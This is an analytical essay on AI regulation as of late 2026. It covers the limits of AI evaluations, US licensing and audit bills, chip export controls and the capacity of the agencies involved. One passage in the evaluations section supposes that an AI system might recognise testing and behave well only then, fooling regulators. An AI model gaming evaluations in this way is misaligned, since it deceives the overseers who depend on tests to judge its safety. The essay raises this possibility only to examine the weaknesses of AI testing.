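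### Clinical trials and AI evaluations

A large clinical trial usually assigns patients at random to receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment, often without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. If one group does better, the drug is probably the reason. Researchers can count the outcomes that matter, such as deaths and recoveries. The drug that patients later buy is the same molecule the company tested.

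AI evaluations lack most of these advantages. Testers give a system a set of tasks and record whether it misbehaves or can do something dangerous. If it doesn't plan a cyberattack when asked, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. They can't let a real catastrophe happen just to count it, so they rely on proxies. The system may also change after the test. Anderljung and colleagues warned that people find new ways to enhance a model once it is in use, and wanted developers to repeat the risk assessment whenever they learn something significant about its capabilities.

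Rare failures are hard to detect with either kind of test. If a test produces no failures in n independent attempts, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A trial with 3,000 patients can therefore rule out only side effects more common than about one in 1,000, which is why clots that affected roughly one recipient in 40,000 to 100,000 became apparent only after mass vaccination had begun. To rule out an AI failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 runs without a failure. A model that failed at that rate while handling 100 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures a day.

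AI testers have an advantage over drug companies because they can run identical copies of a model thousands of times in a night, while recruiting patients for a drug trial may take years. They can also examine the model's internal computations. Their tests put no volunteers at risk, as long as the test environment contains the system.

But cheap testing also lets a company adjust a model that fails and resubmit it the next week. In the example above, a dangerous system has about a 2 percent chance of scoring over +1 on a single attempt. If the changes don't make it safer and its score varies independently each time, it has about a 21 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator would need to limit resubmissions or count the earlier failures.

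A harder problem is that a capable AI system might recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Anderljung and colleagues considered it rash to dismiss the possibility that future systems will deceive their users. A dangerous system that behaved well only during testing would raise its average score from −1 towards +1. If it reached +1, no pass mark could separate it from a safe system, however many times the regulator repeated the test. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. For now, an AI licensing office would have much weaker evidence than the FDA gets from drug companies, and even a very competent office would make many errors.

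### The bills of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not have released a model unless they complied. This came close to licensing, but developers only had to take part in the testing. They did not have to reach a fixed score, and the regulator did not have to judge the model safe. The department could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but only Congress could approve it, so the definition would have been slow to update.

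The next large proposal moved away from government testing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check whether they were following their own safety plans. Before releasing a model, developers would also have had to publish the risks they had assessed and what they had done about them. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

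Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, kept the idea of licensing the auditors. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan later rewrote the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the planned changes included audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

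Two stronger bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It calls the SAFE AI Act stronger overall. That Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

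Other proposals would give the government less power over releases. Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if a judge approved and the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

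| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who decides | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Commerce Department can block | The company can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer and independent evaluators | A judge can approve a block | The company can release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary can block | The model must still meet federal standards |
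| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Regulator must approve | The company has to wait |

The last column matters most for the comparison with the pandemic. If a licensing office is slow or overworked, safe models wait for approval, as COVID-19 tests did in 2020, but if the office can only block models, the same delays let dangerous ones go on sale. If AI regulators are as slow as health agencies were, we should therefore expect mostly false refusals under the MONITOR Act and mostly false approvals under the FRONTIER Act. The burden of proof also differs. Doubtful evidence counts against a company seeking a licence, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to convince a judge that disaster is imminent, which is hard to do with the kind of evidence that AI evaluations produce.

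None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In September, Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

### Audits and the White House accord

Some states already require parts of this system. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 create a state framework for verifying that auditors are independent.

These laws can give a regulator better evidence, and a future licensing office would need trustworthy auditors anyway. But an audit law requires a company to open its work to inspection, while a licence requires it to wait for permission. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety plan can also find that it fully complies with a weak plan. California's laws provide for approving auditors, but they don't give anyone in the state government the job of approving models.

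Federal law could still remove some of the state requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, though Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand.

The White House accord of September 2026 has less legal force than any of these. Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and called it "morally binding". It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff objects that there is "too much profit motive" for voluntary promises to be enough, since a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind its rivals.

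In a companion conversation to the exchange about COVID-19, Carl Shulman gave Ngo and Yudkowsky a similar warning. He said the treaty against biological weapons had no means of verification because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons, while the nuclear and chemical agreements had verification that worked. He suggested that the AI equivalent would be for governments to sign an unenforced statement of safety principles and then keep building dangerous systems. Yudkowsky found that very plausible.

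The accord includes outside auditors, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December. The administration has also shown that it can stop a model without a licensing law. AFP reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. A licensing statute would add a fixed trigger, a stated standard of evidence, and a decision that a company could challenge in court.

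## What does the record of chip export controls show?

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, while governments have mostly only debated licences for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the licensing, has set performance limits, ruled on applications, pursued smugglers and rewritten its rules several times under two presidents. This record is the most direct evidence we have of how a government performs when it governs frontier AI.

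### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. BIS applies it by publishing technical descriptions of sensitive goods, software and technology. An exporter whose product matches a description needs a licence to send it to certain countries.

The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. BIS set its main limit at 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100.

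BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The department usually refuses these licences.

Exporters state the product, quantity, buyer and intended use in their applications. Officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review each application and can attach conditions. After delivery, BIS officers abroad can make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. In China, they need the government's cooperation. A person who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

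The United States claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad using American technology or equipment. Without that claim, the controls would have little effect, because most of the controlled chips are made in Taiwan.

The 2018 Act frees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from having to take public comments before it issues a rule, and from much of the court review that other agencies face. BIS normally issues an interim final rule, which binds companies while the comments come in. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that BIS released the first chip rule on 7 October 2022 and asked for comments on measures it had already imposed. If BIS had published a draft first, Chinese buyers would have known how long they had to stock up. But without that stage, BIS often learns about a gap in a rule only when somebody exploits it.

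### A small group of companies

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. A government that can influence these few firms can affect almost the whole supply of advanced AI chips.

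Chip export controls depend on far fewer people and governments than pandemic restrictions do. A lockdown works only if millions of people change how they live, and in the United States fifty state governments had their own say over restrictions. The federal government alone controls exports, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts a chip, a handful of companies stop legal sales, sometimes within days.

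There are far more companies to watch further down the supply chain. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and data-centre operators in dozens of countries, and one server with eight chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars and fit in a van. So BIS can stop a sale fairly easily, but finds it much harder to track a chip after it is sold.

### Thresholds and redesigned chips

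The Bureau of Industry and Security has said the October 2022 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own for military advantage. The first rule covered chips that had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of connected chips.

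A month later, Nvidia announced the A800, a chip for China. It calculated as fast as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also began measuring performance density, which is the total performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies could not get around the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the lower of the new limits, 2,400. Its density of about 2.9 was also below the relevant limit of 3.2.

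| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then reversed twice |
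| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The October 2023 revision improved the controls, since the H800 had matched the H100's performance score and the H20 has only about 15 percent of it. But BIS had written its limits mainly with training in mind, and the H20 can read its memory faster than an H100, which helps when a company is running a finished model for many users.

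Two further rules dealt with Chinese chipmaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American authority over chipmaking equipment from other countries and restricted high-bandwidth memory. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging firms to check who they were really working for. By then TSMC had filled orders from a Chinese design firm for parts that ended up in processors made by Huawei, a Chinese technology company and Nvidia's main rival in China. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these parts. If the officials were right, Huawei was supplied for a year or more because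 of one failure to check a customer.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, with new controls on the weights of some AI models. The rule would have capped the number of chips that many friendly countries could buy. Allied governments and chip companies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

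BIS did not formally rescind the diffusion rule until November 2026, and for those eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule was not "worth replacing" and that other action on chips was coming.

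The government could issue the diffusion rule without consultation, so it finished the rule quickly, before a change of president, but the rule did not last. The reporting rule failed in the same month, while it was still a draft.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need licences to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

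In December 2025 Trump went much further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's performance score. On the day he announced this, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It had previously refused such applications by default, but would now consider each on its merits. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government took its share, now 25 percent, as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

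The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the licence data public in November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS approved 75,000 of about 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba. It approved all 150,000 requested for Tencent, even though the Pentagon had put Tencent on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson said the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

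Approving chip sales to China did not quickly lead to many exports. On 14 July 2026, two months after Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far".

This testimony doesn't show that American restrictions were working, because Beijing was also limiting imports to help domestic chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express reports that several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each by the autumn, and cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 more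 were waiting in Hong Kong.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. In the previous quarter, the share was less than 1 percent. Sales for the two quarters total less than $4 billion, but 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Either the figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales.

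### The position in December 2026

Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, including ones the US government had approved. It has not explained why.

Two days later BIS closed a gap that had been open for years. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Data centres went up in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, computing power above a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil,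 with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The remote access rule had an unusual origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. BIS now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable", so the government may have trouble punishing anyone who relied on the earlier advice.

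Congress may soon go further. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had approved adding three bills to the annual defence act. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. None had passed at that point.

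### Enforcement and smuggling

In fiscal year 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to control every sensitive export, from machine tools to chemicals. The FDA spends roughly $7 billion a year, though on a much wider range of work. For years, BIS had one officer for end-use checks across Southeast Asia.

BIS's licensing staff used to keep up with applications. In the 2023 fiscal year they handled about 38,000 applications of all kinds in an average of 38 days, and refused only about 2 percent. In August 2025, however, Reuters reported that turmoil at BIS had left thousands of applications waiting, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. The administration can still speed up licensing when it wants to. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites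 three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster.

At least one approval looks questionable. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of a buyer called New Matrix, whose listed address near Beijing was an empty building. Company records tied its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front. End-use checks are meant to find things like an empty office, but reporters found this one first. The empty office doesn't prove that New Matrix plans to divert chips.

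In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported a month earlier that officials were holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list.

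At the same hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, objected to guidance from May about Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. Chinese subsidiaries abroad may have obtained Blackwell chips through a loophole, and Huizenga asked why the guidance let the companies keep them. Kessler said any company without a licence should report its own violation.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate relies on press reports and other indirect evidence.

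In July 2025, the Financial Times drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of chips was smuggled in the three months after the H20 restriction. If each chip cost $30,000 to $60,000, that is about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 70,000 to 130,000 a year at the same rate. Both methods give around 100,000 chips a year, though they may share some sources.

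American prosecutors have uncovered a small part of this smuggling. A case announced in December 2025 involved at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Sellers are supposed to be the first check on who gets restricted chips. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply such chips to China. Congressional committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed on 1 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority's account, says he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made.

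The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold to a customer it expected to divert them. The legal question will be what Nvidia knew, and export law treats a company that deliberately avoids finding out as if it knew.

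### Did the controls limit Chinese computing power?

Some of the best evidence that the controls constrained Chinese AI developers comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The licence data also support this. Alibaba probably wouldn't have asked for 950,000 American chips in 2026 if good domestic ones had been plentiful, even if it asked for more than it expected to get.

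Chinese factories had not filled the gap by 2025. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, though he had a reason to present the controls as effective. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only a minority of existing systems, and American companies would have had a lead without the controls because they were spending more. The United States does have a lead, but nobody has shown how much of it the controls caused.

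Smuggling accounted for only part of the shortfall. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China in 2024. At 15 percent of an H100's raw performance each, these would equal about 150,000 H100s, close to Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for smuggling that year. The H20, a legal chip designed to fit the rules, may therefore have contributed about as much computing power as smuggling. The 879,000 chips that BIS later approved would have contributed several times more than either.

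The case against the controls is stronger than it looks from the smuggling figures alone. Huang's main argument, which The Business Times considers the strongest remaining one, is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports this. It could have let Chinese companies import hundreds of thousands of H200s but held most of them back to help domestic suppliers. China might have felt less need to do that if it had never lost access to American chips.

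The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, and DeepSeek's V3 performed well for the modest amount of computing it used. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China retaliated with broad new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States suspended the ownership rule within two months as part of a trade truce.

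China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so it would probably have supported Huawei even without the controls. Efficient methods also help whoever has more chips to use them on. The controls seem to have slowed China's access to computing power without stopping it, while giving its own chip industry a larger market. Whether they were worthwhile depends on when advanced AI arrives. A delay of a few years matters a lot if the decisive systems are built in that time, but much less if China has caught up in chipmaking by the time they are built.

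### Comparing the failures with those of the pandemic

| Kind of failure | Example in chip controls | How long it lasted | Closest pandemic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold design | The A800 and H800 needed no licence | 11 months | The FDA's antibody-test policy (7 weeks) |
| Enforcement | Smuggling through third countries | Continuing | British contact tracing |
| Political reversal | Changes on the H20 and H200 | Continuing | Weak restrictions in England in autumn 2020 |
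| Allied coordination | Japan and the Netherlands followed late | 9 to 11 months | Different rules in the four UK nations |

BIS's mistakes over thresholds resemble the FDA's decision to let companies sell antibody tests without review. In both cases the agency wrote a rule that left out something important, and companies immediately took advantage. The FDA corrected its mistake faster. BIS took 11 months to address the A800 and about three years to address rented chips clearly. It could have issued a new rule at any time, so legal procedure cannot explain those delays. Officials had to understand the market, agree with other departments and withstand industry pressure, and the pandemic required the same kind of analysis and coordination. But each Nvidia redesign reduced performance or link speed, so a flawed threshold was still partly effective, whereas a contaminated test kit was close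 to useless.

Enforcement looks more like contact tracing, because a small office has to find things that people have reasons to hide. In Wilson's terms, BIS can see its own work, such as the licences it grants, but can hardly see how many chips have been smuggled. Money and tracking technology could help, as they did with British contact tracing once ministers paid for it. Smuggled chips also don't multiply as infections do, so missing 10 percent of the trade this month doesn't make next month's task any larger.

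The United States restricted chipmaking equipment months before its allies did. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September, and Chinese companies bought equipment in the meantime. In the first half of 2024, China still accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales, mostly of older models that the rules allowed. Countries could act alone to protect their own populations in the pandemic, but a chip control may achieve almost nothing if one important supplier ignores it. Coordination therefore matters more for chip controls, although only a few governments have to agree.

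Political reversals are the problem that a more competent agency could do least to fix. English ministers in autumn 2020 had good advice and acted too weakly on it, and the mask guidance changed partly because the evidence changed. The H20 and H200 decisions, by contrast, followed lobbying and trade talks with Beijing. Even an official who judged every application perfectly would have had to work under four different policies on sales to China in less than a year. Predictions about AI governance based on the pandemic therefore can't assume that a technically sound office will lead to steady policy.

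The record also complicates the pessimism of Krakovna and Soares. The first controls came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, when few voters had heard of frontier AI and no disaster had forced anyone to act. The government saw a danger early and took a costly step against the wishes of one of its most valuable companies, which Krakovna and Soares thought governments could not do. But it feared China's military, not a loss of control over AI, and it became willing to trade the restrictions away once it wanted something else from Beijing.

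## Do different agencies and national-security framing matter?

The Bureau of Industry and Security could act early on chips partly because its job already included keeping technology from foreign militaries. Most other bodies that deal with frontier AI also differ from those that handled COVID-19, and several of the American ones belong to the defence and intelligence services. The pandemic may be a poor guide to how governments will handle AI if these bodies are more capable than the health agencies, or if governments try harder when they see a threat to national security.

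### Powers, staff and money

The main federal office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for industry. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the new name and described the office as "pro-innovation".

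The table compares CAISI with the other main bodies. The figures for the health agencies are for 2020, and all the figures are approximate.

| Body | Main powers | Staff and yearly budget | Compel or request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pandemic** | | | |
| CDC | Guidance, laboratory work, some quarantine powers | 11,000; $8 billion | Mostly request |
| FDA | Approves or bans medical products | 18,000; $6 billion | Compel |
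| US health department (HHS) | Declares health emergencies, buys supplies | 80,000; over $1 trillion, mostly health insurance | Both |
| US states | Close businesses, require masks | Varies | Compel |
| **Frontier AI** | | | |
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement with companies | At most a few dozen technical staff; $15 million | Request |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Runs classified tests of models' hacking ability | Classified | Request |
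| Energy Department | Supercomputers, nuclear and weapons expertise | Over 10,000; $50 billion | Request |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demands records, sues over deceptive or unfair practices | Over 1,000; $400 million | Compel |
| State attorneys general | Enforce state AI and consumer laws | Varies | Compel |
| EU AI Office | Demands information, evaluates models, supports fines | Over 100; no separate figure | Compel |
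| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement with companies | Over 100; £50 million at its launch | Request |

In the American pandemic response, the CDC had much of the expertise but little power over the public. It could recommend masks, but governors could require them. When it used an old quarantine law to ban evictions, the Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021. Similarly, in American AI governance, CAISI and the NSA employ people who can test a model, but it is the FTC, the state attorneys general and the export-control office that can punish a company. The EU AI Office has both expertise and power, as the FDA does for medicines.

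CAISI is also very small. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, including part of a temporary loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so this would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent nothing on other staff or computing power. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts CAISI's regular appropriation at $10 million, about half of one percent of NIST's $1.85 billion.

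IFP estimates that a minimal version of the office would need $26 million a year, and that carrying out every task the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigned it would take $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. IFP wants CAISI to grow, but officials don't seem to think its estimate absurd. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that the office could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Representative Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million.

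In 2020 the CDC's budget was about 500 times CAISI's present budget, but that money did little to help the two or three scientists who had to make the agency's first COVID-19 test. An agency's total budget is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job. Still, the CDC could have moved people and money to the laboratory making the test, while CAISI has few people and little money to move.

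### Did the CDC's reputation predict its performance?

Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis tried to measure the quality of agencies' staff in *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (2018). They used a 2014 survey in which US federal executives rated the skill of other agencies' workforces. Some executives rated more harshly than others, so they used a statistical model to correct for this when scoring each agency.

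The raters had worked inside the government, and many had dealt with the agencies they judged. But their answers are opinions, and an executive who knows little about an agency may repeat its reputation. Each agency also gets one score for its whole workforce, which hides differences between its laboratories, managers and press office.

The CDC's general reputation before the pandemic was excellent. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, about 80 percent of Americans viewed it favourably, roughly the same share as for NASA. China and the African Union had given their own disease-control agencies the same name. The CDC's science deserved this reputation, since its staff designed a usable test faster than they ever had before. But outsiders could not infer from it whether a small research group could manufacture test kits, and few had ever had reason to ask.

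The CDC's reputation may even have made the failure worse. The FDA assumed that the CDC's kit was in wide use. An agency with a weaker reputation might have faced harder questions sooner.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, has a similar standing in its own field. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, praises the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". That expertise should carry over fairly well to judging whether an AI model can break into computers. It is much weaker evidence that the NSA can tell whether a model would deceive its developer or help someone make a pathogen.

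Security agencies have also failed at coordination and analysis, the two capacities that AI governance shares most with pandemic response. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA and the FBI failed to share what they knew about two of the hijackers. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

A third case is closer to AI. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years to use it for spying. Somebody obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix in March, after the NSA warned it, but many organisations had not installed it. An agency that both attacks and defends computers has a reason to keep a dangerous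 discovery secret, and it would have the same reason if it found something dangerous in an AI model.

### Governments depend on companies for information

The people who regulate frontier AI mostly learn about it from the companies that build it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, compares the two sides' resources. It cites an estimate that the largest data-centre companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 with a commitment of £100 million over two years, and the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act.

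On these figures, the companies' yearly investment is roughly 8,000 times the British institute's original yearly budget. The ratio exaggerates the problem, since inspectors don't need to spend as much as the businesses they inspect. Drug companies, for example, spend far more than the FDA. Most of the $527 billion also pays for buildings and chips. IFP's $84 million is a better measure of what the work costs, and any rich government could afford that.

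Access to AI developers' information is harder to buy. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most regulators rely on developers' own reports or voluntary agreements. Regulators often can't make a company hand over its training data or safety test results, which companies treat as trade secrets.

CAISI is at a disadvantage compared with agencies in the pandemic because nobody outside a developer can examine an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission. Once China had published the virus's genome, any competent laboratory in the world could work on a test, and hospitals could count their patients without asking a company. The FDA does depend on companies for drug data, but it can refuse to approve a drug until it gets that data. CAISI has no similar power, because developers don't need its approval to release a model.

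According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force in 2026 after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that helps defend the country's power grids and water systems still had no access to it. Experts had been warning for over a year that models were approaching this level of capability. Krakovna described a similar failure to prepare in the month before COVID-19 reached the West.

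President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would therefore not be covered.

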